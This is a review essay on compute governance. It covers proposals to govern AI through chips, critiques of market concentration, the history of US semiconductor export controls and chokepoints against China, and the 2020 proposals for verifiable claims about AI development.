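| Excludable | Partly: less able to evade governance | Only as a research question | Not listed | Yes |
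| Quantifiable | Not listed | Only as a research question | Mentioned outside the list | Yes |
| Concentrated supply | Production is more centralised | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The main addition was excludability, the ability to keep others from using a chip, although governments had been relying on it for export controls since 2022. Whoever has a chip can cut the network connection through which users send it instructions. If a hacker breaks in, the owner can remove them after noticing. Information is much harder to take back. For example, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed.

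Detectability and concentrated supply appear in all four lists. Sastry and colleagues say that concentration also strengthens the other three properties, because chips are easier to count, track and withhold when few firms make them. The properties could therefore weaken together if many new companies learned to make advanced AI chips, since governments would find it harder to know who had the chips and to withhold them.

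The survey also explains why governments should regulate the development of AI. In most industries, they regulate the sale or use of a product and hold manufacturers liable for the harm it causes. Sastry and colleagues argue that this would not be enough for the most severe risks from AI, partly because it is difficult to find every copy of a trained model. A model used on a small scale can also do damage on a large one, for example if it designs a pathogen and the user shares the design. Some risks could even arise inside the company that built the model, before it released anything. These arguments apply only to models that could plausibly cause such harm, so the survey proposes overseeing the development of only those models.

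### Twelve policies, few of them ready

Sastry and colleagues described four possible policies for each of the three capacities that compute can give a government (visibility, allocation and enforcement). To improve visibility, governments could estimate other countries' AI capabilities from public information, require reports of large training runs, set up an international register of AI chips, or monitor computing workloads in ways that protect privacy. For enforcement, chips could have built-in limits on how many others they can connect to, or stop working without a valid licence. Risky training runs could also require approval from several parties before they started, or cloud providers could cut off customers who broke the rules.

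The allocation policies range from existing subsidies to a large international project. The mildest is to give compute to socially useful research. Sastry and colleagues connect this with "differential technological development", the idea that society can reduce risk by developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. A government might subsidise compute for AI systems that defend against cyberattacks, for example. They also acknowledge the question Anderljung raised in 2021 of whether to provide compute rather than money, since many economists think that giving people money works better than giving them goods.

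Another allocation policy would redistribute compute between countries. Export controls already do this by taking access away from some states. Sastry and colleagues suggest giving poorer countries more access by reserving some existing capacity for them at subsidised prices. Shipping chips to those countries would often achieve less, because a large data centre also needs electricity, water and specialised staff. They note a conflict with other aims of compute governance, because governments that prefer to keep chips in states that can prevent misuse and diversion will mostly exclude poor countries, whose institutions tend to be weaker.

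More drastically, governments could slow AI progress as a whole. The simplest method would be an annual quota on chip production. Sastry and colleagues point out that a quota would raise prices, hurt the users least able to pay them and discourage companies from building factories. It also wouldn't let the government decide who got the chips.

A "compute reserve" might avoid some of these problems. One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then sell them or rent them out at a chosen pace. If AI seemed to be advancing too quickly, the reserve might release only half of the chips customers had ordered in the past six months and hold the rest for at least six more. Meanwhile, it could rent out the held chips for less risky work to recover some of its costs. Chipmakers would still have a reason to expand, because someone would buy everything they made.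 But the reserve would need a lot of money up front, its chips would lose value as better ones came out, and a few officials would have power over an entire technical field. Sastry and colleagues leave open whether any government should have such power.

The last allocation policy is a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. Countries would jointly fund a large computing cluster and share the results. Rivals could build trust by gradually increasing their contributions, since the more a country had contributed, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of the same size. The project could also stop if a member raised a safety concern. But an oppressive government might gain control of it, and nobody had agreed how to run it.

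Governments had implemented only some of the simpler policies, such as reporting duties, subsidies and export controls. Sastry and colleagues call enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and say nobody has proved its mechanisms feasible or robust. They leave out many of the security and engineering problems and describe many of their policies as sketches. The survey therefore shows many things governments might do with compute, but it gives much less evidence that most of them would work.

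An appendix to the survey compares compute with uranium to show that governments can control a dangerous technology through a physical input. Inspectors and regulators track uranium from the mine to the enrichment plant, and the survey attributes the small number of nuclear-armed states partly to this system. Compute has the advantage of a more concentrated supply chain, which makes it easier to control. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each item on the international control list for nuclear technology, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

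Sastry and colleagues themselves explain that the comparison with uranium fails in an important way. Building a nuclear weapon from its design still requires uranium, but someone with a trained model's weights can run it without the compute that went into training it, so one leak can undo the control. Chips also emit no radiation, which makes them harder to detect at a border.

### Guardrails

Sastry and colleagues warned that compute governance could expose private information, leak trade secrets, slow economic growth and concentrate power. They proposed five guardrails:

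1. Leave small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing alone.
2. Use methods that protect privacy, such as technology that tells a regulator whether a computation followed the rules and nothing else.
3. Use compute controls only for harms that governments need to prevent in advance, because nobody could compensate for them afterwards.
4. Review the controlled technologies and thresholds at least once a year.
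5. Put legal limits on what regulators may do, and add protections such as judicial review and support for whistleblowers.

To show that the first guardrail was practical, they estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They also argued that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would affect only large companies, since renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million.

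This figure understates their case. Their footnote prices a training run the size of GPT-4's, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and assumes that an H100 chip achieves 30% of its theoretical speed and costs $5.60 an hour:

2 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second × 0.3) ≈ 19 million chip-hours ≈ $105 million

A run at the threshold is five times larger, so on the same assumptions it would cost about $520 million.

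The first guardrail exempts small-scale computing, but people will be able to do more with such computing as algorithms and chips improve, including dangerous things. Sastry and colleagues accept this and argue that society should use the time before then, and the large computers it can still govern, to develop defences. Their proposal therefore depends on someone building those defences, and limits on hardware can't ensure that anyone will.

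### Concentration as the problem

Five months before the survey came out, Vipra and Myers West (2023) had treated the same concentrated supply chain as the main problem in *Computational Power and AI*, written for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of technology companies. In their view, control over compute decides who can build AI, what kind they build and who profits. It lets a few firms charge high prices to everyone who depends on them, and a failure at one firm can affect all its customers.

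In 2023, a shortage of chips was affecting even the largest companies. Microsoft had begun to list the availability of GPUs as a business risk and was reportedly rationing access to its own hardware. Start-ups had to get compute from large technology companies or use models hosted by those companies' partners. According to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, some companies were spending more than 80% of their capital on compute.

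Vipra and Myers West also questioned why AI models had become so large. They drew on Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware. Cloud companies have already paid for huge data centres, so they profit when AI research continues in a direction that needs them. If this is right, the link between compute and capability results partly from commercial choices, and different choices could weaken it. The scaling results don't depend on who profits, but they describe only the kinds of models that researchers decided to build.

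Public compute funds looked less promising from this point of view. Governments were investing hundreds of millions of dollars (the UK had announced £100 million), while Amazon planned to spend $35 billion on data centres in Virginia alone. An early version of the US plan for a national research cloud would have amounted to contracts with one or more of the big cloud providers. Vipra and Myers West argued that giving researchers access to compute would not change the market that had excluded them. Sastry and colleagues similarly conceded that subsidies given as cloud credits can reinforce the power of the largest providers.

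The two approaches partly conflict over what to do about concentration. More cloud providers and chip designers would reduce the market power that worried AI Now, but would also give regulators more companies to watch. Vipra and Myers West also pointed to non-discrimination rules, which require the owner of essential infrastructure to treat customers equally. These rules would not change the number of chip factories, and they would conflict with compute governance only where a provider had to refuse a risky customer. A law could make an exception for such cases.

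### Ties to the AI industry

Vipra and Myers West observed that companies that control compute have an incentive to protect their position by any available means, including policy advocacy. They also criticised people who recommended export controls to reduce existential risk while ignoring the harm AI was already doing. Both remarks are relevant to a field that was concerned with extreme risks and worked closely with OpenAI, though they were made before the 2024 survey came out.

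Critics of licensing made a related objection. One prominent proposal would require companies to get a licence to use large amounts of AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard among those who feared that such schemes would concentrate power, keep out competitors or let established companies, which would include OpenAI, influence the regulator for their own benefit.

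The survey lists such regulatory capture among the risks of compute governance, but its exemption for small-scale computing does more to address the concern. In early 2024 no publicly known model had reached 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a duty starting at that level would apply first to OpenAI and its largest rivals. The survey also recommends that regulators, not cloud companies, decide who may use large amounts of compute, because cloud companies have a financial incentive to approve too many customers.

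The exemption protects smaller companies only if the threshold rises as computation gets cheaper. If the amount of computation a dollar buys kept growing at Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year, a training run that cost $520 million would cost about $70 million five years later, and many more companies could afford it. A yearly review could raise the threshold to keep them exempt. But better algorithms would also let a run of that size produce a more capable model, which would give a regulator worried about dangerous models a reason to keep the threshold where it is or even lower it.

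## National-security research on semiconductors

The US government had restricted exports of powerful computers since the Cold War, so it had already dealt with thresholds that became outdated as computing got cheaper. A second group of researchers came to AI chips through this area of trade and defence policy. They mainly wanted to preserve the US lead over China, and they produced most of the supply-chain analysis that compute governance later relied on.

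### Limits on computer exports

In the 1990s US officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence to send a machine above a certain speed to countries such as China, Russia and India. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the limit from January 1996 was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in these countries and 2,000 for military ones. In August 2000 President Clinton replaced both with a single limit of 28,000. In January 2002 President Bush raised it from 85,000 to 190,000. Nvidia's H100 chip is about 5,000 times faster than this limit allowed, though it reaches this speed with less precise numbers.

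GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) puts the total increase in the limit since 1993 at nearly a thousandfold. Moore's law would explain only about a sixteenfold rise over those eight years. Manufacturers were also putting more processors into each machine, and they lobbied for higher limits. The Bush administration justified the 2002 increase by predicting that ten companies would soon sell 32-processor Intel servers with a performance close to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted the companies and found that only one was making such a server. The government had taken the prediction from the industry without checking it, so in this case the limit rose before ordinary machines had reached that level.

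A more basic problem was that the rules applied to single computers, so a buyer could link many machines that were each below the limit. By 1999, engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective. One Indian facility that the US government had listed as a weapons-proliferation risk was advertising its own cluster design.

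Officials disagreed about how much clustering weakened the controls. Experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory said a cluster was easier to build than to operate, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 found that clusters could not match a single high-performance computer. The State Department thought clustering had made the controls unworkable. AI developers now train their largest models on clusters of thousands of chips, so a limit on the speed of a finished computer would do little to stop them. The next group of researchers therefore looked further up the supply chain.

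### Why attention moved to chipmaking equipment

In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on export controls for emerging technologies, including AI. CSET, the think tank whose work on chip supply Anderljung later cited, replied the following January. Its staff warned in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) of substantial security risks if democratic countries lost their lead in AI.

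A year later, Flynn (2020) considered what a government might control in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. He thought restrictions on general-purpose AI software would fail. Companies have no reason to stop it from spreading, because when they give it away, outsiders improve it for free and new employees already know how to use it. Restrictions would also damage American research and annoy the researchers whose help the government wanted. Existing rules covered specialised military software and data.

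Flynn considered the machines used to make chips a much better target. US firms had 47% of the market for this equipment, Japanese firms 30% and Dutch firms 17%. One company made only a few dozen of the most advanced lithography machines a year, at $116 million each, and could not keep up with orders. A government could track these machines, and a thief would find them very hard to move or copy.

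Equipment controls affect AI only if developers need advanced chips. *AI Chips*, a 2020 CSET report by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, argued that they do. Older AI chips have larger transistors that are slower and use more electricity, so developing an AI system with them costs at least ten times as much in total. Few developers can afford that when training a leading model already costs tens of millions of dollars. The argument applies less to a government that is willing to pay far more than a company would.

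### The chokepoints, stage by stage

In *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) divided chip production into parts and rated China's ability in each. They called a part a chokepoint if advanced chips required it, only the United States and its allies produced it, and China had little or no ability to make it. They estimated that US companies contributed 39% of the supply chain's value in 2019, companies from allied countries 53% and Chinese companies 6%.

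| Stage | Share of total value | Largest shares by company headquarters, 2019 | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | 29.8% | US 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
| Design software | 1.5% | US 96% | under 1% |
| Licensed parts of designs | 0.9% | US 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | US 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
| Fabrication equipment | 14.9% | US 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
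| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | Taiwan 29%, US 28% | 14% |

These figures cover every kind of chip, including memory and simple components for cars. The supply of chips used in AI was much more concentrated.

Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, dominated the $11.9 billion market for standalone graphics processors, the chips most used for AI training. China's only significant supplier, Jingjia Micro, had sales of $36 million, mostly to the military. But chip design was a fairly weak chokepoint, because Huawei had designed an AI training chip, the Ascend 910, that was competitive with the leading products. Huawei still relied on the British company Arm for licensed designs and on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC for manufacturing.

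A modern chip has billions of transistors, too many for engineers to arrange by hand, so they use specialised design software. This software accounts for very little of the industry's value, but nobody can design an advanced chip without it, and almost all of it was American.

The chip industry labels each generation of manufacturing technology, or "node", with a length in nanometres (nm). Each new node has a smaller number and fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. Fewer companies have kept up with each new node, because a leading factory now costs more than $10 billion. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted 94 chipmakers with existing or planned capacity at 180 nm or below, a technology from 1999. At 5 nm, which reached mass production in 2020, there were three: TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and America's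 Intel, which was still some years away from producing at that node. TSMC alone had 54% of the foundry market for logic chips, the type that performs calculations.

China's most advanced chipmaker, SMIC, had reached 14 nm, three generations behind the leading edge. Khan and Flynn estimated that it had 2.6% of world capacity at 16 nm and below, but warned that much of this capacity was only planned. In January 2021, Khan and colleagues estimated its actual output at 6,000 wafers a month, or 0.2%.

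A lithography machine uses light to transfer a pattern from a plate to a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other tools then carve the pattern into the layer below. Light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer patterns. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and chipmakers need them to mass-produce 5 nm chips. ASML of the Netherlands was the only supplier of EUV machines. The next best type, the argon fluoride immersion machine, uses a wavelength of 193 nm and can make chips down to 7 nm. ASML and Nikon of Japan were its only suppliers.

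Khan and colleagues considered lithography China's most important chokepoint. China's leading lithography manufacturer, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, had reportedly built a 90 nm machine, but no chipmaker was using it for mass production. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts, and a rival would have to build one fast and reliable enough for factory use.

American and Japanese companies led in most chipmaking tools other than lithography machines, including those that deposit thin films on a wafer or implant atoms in it. China had made more progress in these tools than in lithography, particularly in etching. Advanced lithography machines were the most important chokepoint, but the United States made none of them, so it could not block China's access without Dutch and Japanese help.

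### Equipment or chips

*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan 2019) had already identified lithography as a key constraint on China. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021) set out a sequence of policies based on this analysis. The United States and its allies would first refuse to sell China the equipment for advanced chip factories, so that China would have to keep importing advanced chips. They would then allow chip sales for civilian purposes, but not to the Chinese military or to buyers who would use the chips for things like mass surveillance.

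The order mattered because a country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to make them. Flynn's example was the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. When US export controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, the builders used Chinese ones, possibly made with imported equipment. Less than a year and a half later, TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world. Flynn estimated that the controls had moved hundreds of millions of dollars from Intel to the Chinese industry.

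This shows that a state can replace a foreign chip in one prestigious project, but it is weaker evidence that a state can do so across a whole industry. Khan and colleagues reported that Chinese processors still had few civilian customers several years later, and that large Chinese businesses imported 95% of the central processors they used.

Khan also had to decide how advanced a machine should be before the allies refused to sell it. He compared four possible cut-offs:

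| Equipment refused for nodes at or below | Cost of using the best chips still possible, relative to 5 nm chips | Projected Chinese equipment purchases affected in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
| 5 nm | less than 2 times | none |

The 45 nm cut-off looks strongest, but China already had many factories at that level, and the rule would cost equipment makers the most sales. Khan thought 28 or 16 nm would work for longer. He saw the 5 nm cut-off as a fallback, because China could still make 7 nm chips, which are only slightly worse. Yet the policy in force was close to the 5 nm cut-off. The Dutch government had decided in 2019 not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China, but Chinese factories could still buy immersion machines. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* pointed out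 that other controls on chipmaking technology had little effect, since the US government approved most licence applications.

### Lost sales and Chinese self-sufficiency

One objection to controls was that they would hurt equipment makers, which earned a lot of money in China. Khan and Flynn replied that global demand for chips doesn't depend on where factories are. If China built fewer factories, companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would build more and buy the same machines. They quoted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who said that if the company couldn't ship to one customer or country, it would ship to another. ASML could expect to do this with EUV machines because it had more orders than it could fill. His statement is weaker evidence about companies selling ordinary tools that Chinese factories could get elsewhere.

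Khan accepted that export controls could harm the American chip industry if the United States imposed them alone, because customers would switch to foreign suppliers. He cited analyses suggesting that broad unilateral controls would cause the industry to decline. Even a system that approved most licences could do almost as much damage, because buyers would worry about delays. He therefore wanted all the producing countries to impose controls together, and only on products that China could not make itself.

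After the United States tightened its export controls, a later study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, presented the critics' case. It concludes that the controls "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to stop using American equipment by giving Chinese chipmakers a reason to choose domestic or third-country suppliers, which left American companies with less revenue to spend on research.

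*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also from CSIS, disputes this. China had called for semiconductor self-sufficiency in a 2006 national plan and had subsidised its equipment makers for more than a decade. One of them, Naura, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the Biden administration's controls.

Both accounts can be partly right. China had long wanted its own chip industry, but it had put little of the money into equipment. One state fund put 65% of the first $12.7 billion it spent into chip factories and only 8% into equipment and materials. Chinese factories that could buy the best foreign machines had little reason to help a domestic supplier improve. Naura's subsidy doesn't show which account is right either, because by 2021 the United States had already restricted sales to Huawei and SMIC.

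Khan had foreseen part of the problem. He wrote that if the allies controlled only lithography, China could spend billions of dollars a year on it and import everything else. He preferred that they control all the equipment chokepoints, since China might then decide that replacing them all was too expensive. This plan was harder to carry out because more countries had to agree on more products.

### The commission's advice in 2021

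The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was an independent body that Congress had created to advise on AI and defence. Its members included Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. In its final report of March 2021, the commission recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinate their licensing and normally refuse to sell China advanced chipmaking equipment, particularly for EUV and immersion lithography.

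According to van Gerven's *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, the commission set the cut-off at equipment that can make chips at 16 nm and below. This was one of the two levels Khan had favoured two months earlier. The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* reports that the commission also wanted to make it official policy to keep China's chip industry two generations behind that of the United States, which was already a long-standing practice.

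For AI chips, the commission proposed much milder measures. Exporters would have to report sales of advanced chips, and the government would block sales that might contribute to human-rights abuses. This again followed CSET's approach of controlling the equipment broadly and the chips narrowly. In October 2022 the US government restricted both, and its chip rules also applied to civilian buyers in China.

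### Shared researchers, different aims

The researchers working on China and those working on the risks of AI knew each other well. In his 2020 paper, Flynn thanked Jade Leung of GovAI and Amanda Askell, who then worked at OpenAI. In the GovAI report *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung, Khan, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reviewed the tools the US government could use to influence AI, and they thanked Flynn, Matheny and Miles Brundage for comments. CSET had worked out which companies controlled the supply chain before GovAI's list of research ideas and Heim's series appeared, so compute governance researchers could build on that work.

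Khan and compute governance researchers wanted to use control over chips for different purposes. Khan thought that if democracies controlled the production of advanced chips, they could ensure that people developed and used AI safely and ethically. He treated the Chinese state's potential use of the technology as the main danger. Compute governance researchers also worried about accidents and misuse involving American models. An embargo on lithography machines would not address those risks, nor would a requirement to report large training runs keep the United States ahead of China.

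The difference also affects how many chips a government should want. Khan recommended subsidies for research and for new American factories, which would increase supply. Sastry and colleagues later considered ways to limit supply, including production quotas and a government reserve of chips. Someone who mainly fears losing to China would probably reject these limits, since they would slow American developers too.

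Both CSET and Anderljung saw advantages in selling chips to China. In CSET's view, continued sales discouraged China from building its own industry and gave the allies something they could threaten to withhold. CSET's approach depended on the restraint that Anderljung urged, because a country that expects to lose its supply will look for another source even if the threat is never carried out.

Khan also worried that the concentration of chipmaking in a small number of factories, which gave the allies power over China, made American companies vulnerable. The United States had only about 10% of the world's chipmaking capacity and none of the most advanced foundries. Nvidia and AMD would be unable to produce their best chips if a crisis cut them off from factories abroad.

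### Concentration in 2026

The chokepoint analysis has held up best for lithography. ASML remains the only supplier of EUV machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that wants stricter controls, says that the United States and its allies have kept these machines out of China. In 2021, Khan estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV machine. The estimate has held for the first half of that decade but could still prove wrong before 2031.

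Leading-edge fabrication is harder to judge. In January 2021 Khan and colleagues said that the Dutch ban would prevent China from making chips more advanced than 7 nm. In 2023 SMIC made a 7 nm chip for a Huawei phone without EUV machines. The chip was one or two generations ahead of SMIC's 14 nm process but within the predicted limit. Chipmakers can do this by exposing the same layer several times with an immersion machine. The extra steps take time and create more opportunities for defects, so each working chip costs more.

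SMIC and Huawei have continued to acquire immersion machines and adapt them for this purpose, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Its study describes Huawei's chip output as a fraction of the US-led industry's, and says that Chinese AI companies lack the compute to serve their models to users around the world. "A fraction" could mean a half or a hundredth, which would have very different consequences for policy. The description supports the claim that China is behind in production, but it doesn't show how quickly the gap is closing.

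Khan's cost estimates show why the number of immersion machines matters so much. He calculated that 7 nm chips would cost less than twice as much to use as 5 nm ones. The leading factories have since moved beyond 5 nm, so the extra cost is now larger, but a government could still pay it. With enough machines, China could make up for some of the difference in quality by producing more chips, if it had the electricity to run them.

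Equipment making remains concentrated. China got much of its equipment from the established suppliers because their governments allowed the sales. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that the leading toolmakers continued to sell China large quantities of highly capable machines. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. Because of these sales, nobody has really tested Khan and Flynn's prediction that equipment makers would lose little money in the long run if they gave up the Chinese market.

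Khan and colleagues' 2021 prediction that the design of memory chips would stop being a major chokepoint now looks doubtful. They reasoned that memory is easier to make than logic and that Chinese firms are good at competing on price. But AI processors now depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that can supply data very quickly. CNAS (2026) recommends stronger controls on this memory, which would make little sense if China could easily produce enough of its own. It also reports that American AI companies can't get as many AI chips as they want, so even customers with unrestricted access still face a shortage.

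The American Enterprise Institute proposes to restrict lithography machines according to their technical performance, to refuse sales to all of China by default, and to limit the servicing of immersion machines already there. In 2021, Khan and the NSCAI recommended refusing to sell immersion machines to China. Khan also suggested stopping foreign companies from repairing equipment that China had imported, so that its advanced factories might gradually lose capacity. In the five years since, further sales have given China many more machines to keep running, and it has had more time to learn how to maintain them without help.

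## The 2020 proposals for verifiable claims about AI development

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) examined how outsiders could check what AI companies said about their own work. Its 59 authors included Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan, who wrote much of CSET's work on chips. The project began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Tim Hwang, who had published his paper on hardware a year earlier, was one of the 35 participants. The workshop covered trust in AI broadly, but the authors later narrowed the subject to testable claims, partly because reviewers' comments made them wary of overreaching.

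### Why principles were not enough

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethical principles. Brundage and colleagues thought this was a useful first step, since a company that publishes a principle accepts it as a fair standard for judging its behaviour. But the principles were not binding, and it was often unclear what they required. Outsiders also couldn't see whether companies followed them, so critics accused the industry of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues compared AI with air travel. Passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, technology and institutions that keep them safe, and a manufacturer's publicity campaign could not replace these.

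Brundage and his co-authors defined a verifiable claim as a statement precise enough to be proved false, for which people can produce evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. "We will follow the data-use rules we have published" comes close to meeting this definition, but "We will act in society's interests" does not, because people could keep disagreeing about what would count against it. The definition is looser than "formal verification" in computer science, which means a mathematical proof that a system has some property. They expected most evidence about AI to fall well short of proof.

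"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" borrowed a method from nuclear and aviation safety called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. Suppose a company claims that it trained a model without using customers' private messages. Its evidence might be a log of every file the training program opened. The argument is that if the log is complete and unaltered, and contains no private messages, the claim is true. An auditor can then challenge a specific part of the argument, for example by showing that engineers could edit the log.

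Verifiable claims might also reduce competitive pressure. A company that can't tell whether its rivals are testing their systems properly has a reason to cut corners before they do. An appendix to the report applies the same reasoning to arms control, where a state that can't check on its rivals may assume they are cheating and cheat too. According to the report, limits on military AI would be at least as hard to verify as claims about civilian AI.

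### Ten mechanisms

The report proposed ten ways to make claims easier to check and grouped them by whether they involved institutions, software or hardware.

| Group | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | Set up a task force on how to conduct and fund independent audits |
| Institutions | Red teaming | Have people attack a system to find its flaws, and share the methods |
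| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Pay outsiders who find problems |
| Institutions | Incident sharing | Tell others when AI systems go wrong |
| Software | Audit trails | Agree what records developers of safety-critical systems must keep |
| Software | Interpretability | Fund research into how models reach their outputs |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Share tools for training on data without exposing it |
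| Hardware | Secure hardware | Build security features into AI chips |
| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | Account in detail for the compute used in one project |
| Hardware | Compute support for academia | Give researchers enough compute to check industry's claims |

Brundage and colleagues expected these mechanisms to bring gradual improvements, but gave three reasons why verifiable claims would not be enough to make companies behave well. Narrow claims are easier to verify than the general ones people care about most, so it is much easier for a company to show that a system passed a particular safety test than to show that the system is safe. A verifiable claim may also go unchecked if nobody demands verification. And when someone shows that a claim is false, the people it harms may not have the power to change anything. Brundage and colleagues concluded that governments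 would need to regulate as well.

### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the chip and its lowest-level software isolate from the rest of the machine. Even an attacker who takes over the main system should be unable to interfere with programs in the enclave or read their data. iPhones, for example, keep facial recognition data in an enclave.

An enclave is more useful to an outsider when combined with remote attestation, which lets a computer prove something about itself to someone elsewhere. In a typical version, it works like this:

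1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a part of the chip that other software can't read.
2. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the program it is running. Any change to the program would produce a different fingerprint.
3. The chip uses the secret key to sign the fingerprint.
4. The outsider checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of the program that is supposed to be running.

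Someone who rents a computer could use this signature to confirm that the provider is running the agreed model and not a cheaper one. The signature shows only which program is running, so someone still has to inspect the program to find out what it does. The proof also fails if an attacker extracts the key. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had already broken the assumptions behind some enclaves, but thought an attacker would usually have to go to extreme lengths.

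The main obstacle to using secure enclaves was that developers trained their largest models on specialised AI chips, for which no enclaves were available. Chipmakers would have to pay for new security features with every design, and many of them were small companies that sold too few chips to recover the cost easily. Speed was a lesser obstacle. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" cited an experiment in which researchers trained a small image-recognition model inside an enclave on an ordinary processor. Each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes, compared with 12.3 minutes without the enclave, and the model's final accuracy was 90.8% instead of 92.4%.

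*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* presented a guarantee that a model would never leave a particular chip as the most promising use. This would make it much harder to steal weights, a central weakness of compute governance. However, a leading model runs on many chips, so the guarantee would have to cover all of them and the connections between them.

Industry has gone further with this hardware proposal than with the other two. Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022 with confidential computing, which combines an isolated environment with remote attestation. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" had raised concerns about the cost to small companies, but Nvidia sells far more chips and can spread the cost more widely. Its customers benefit directly because they can rent chips without letting the cloud provider see their data or models.

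But confidential computing mainly protects a developer's secrets. An outsider learns about the developer's conduct only if the developer agrees to run a program both sides have approved and shares the signed result. The chips have made this more practical, but the developer still needs a reason to agree. Researchers have since proposed using these features to check training runs.

### Accounting for a laboratory's compute

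When the report came out, many developers still reported in their papers how much compute they had used, but they had no standard way of counting it. A project might mix 8-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which place very different demands on a chip, or use several types of chip. It might also start from a model that someone else had trained. Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one AI laboratory account for the compute used in a single project as completely as it could, then report on whether others could do the same.

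*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* proposed detailed accounting of a project's computing power partly because it would help auditors. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and reports that the project under audit used 12 million. The laboratory may have used the other 9.6 million for a related training run that it didn't mention, for serving customers, or for failed experiments, or it may have left the chips idle. The discrepancy alone proves nothing, but the auditor can ask about it, and the laboratory can't answer simply by repeating its account of the original project.

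The method is harder to apply to a large company. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, so an auditor who compared one of them with the company's total compute would find a large discrepancy even if the company had been honest. To find an undisclosed project, the auditor would need records of how the company used all its chips, far more than the single-project account the 2020 report proposed as a trial.

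"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" did not recommend making every developer report its compute comprehensively. Detailed accounting costs money, and it was unclear how to tell whether it had succeeded. The results might make sense only to experts, or the method might work only for projects with a simple training process. The paper also left open who should see the figures, since companies would want to keep some secret. One possibility was to show them to an independent auditor but not to the public. Standardisation seemed more promising, because a growing share of computing took place in very large data centres, so a few operators could introduce a common method for much of the industry.

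Voluntary reporting then declined. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, the hardware and the amount of training compute, citing competition and safety. Brundage and several of his co-authors had worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2020 report. They had praised companies for publishing compute figures but had also expected them to weigh openness against commercial secrecy, and the leading companies mostly chose secrecy. None appears to have published as complete an account as the report called for. Governments later required developers to report training runs above a certain size, which went further than Brundage and his co-authors had been willing to recommend.

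### Compute for the people checking

The last hardware proposal was for governments to spend much more on compute for academics. Others had wanted this to keep universities competitive, but Brundage and colleagues were interested in academics as checkers with no financial stake in the results. They described four ways in which researchers could use the compute:

- **Build open alternatives to commercial systems.** Companies still published much of their research, so the cost of training was often what stopped others from reproducing it.
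- **Test commercial models more thoroughly.** Researchers can send questions to a company's model over the internet without much compute, but they may find more problems if they can run a copy themselves.
- **Use AI to test AI.** Automated searches for hidden biases and failures might need a lot of compute as models became more complex.
- **Repeat training runs.** This would show whether a developer had told the truth about how much compute a system needed.

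*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledged that checking a model might take less compute than building it. But it assumed that more compute would generally help, because a tester may need to run a model many times. It favored government funding over company funding because a company might cut its support when business was bad.

Much of this depended on companies continuing to publish their work. A university with thousands of chips still can't run its own copy of a closed model, because the company keeps the weights, and it can't repeat a training run without knowing the data and methods. For closed models, researchers now need access more than chips, and public money for supercomputers doesn't provide that access.

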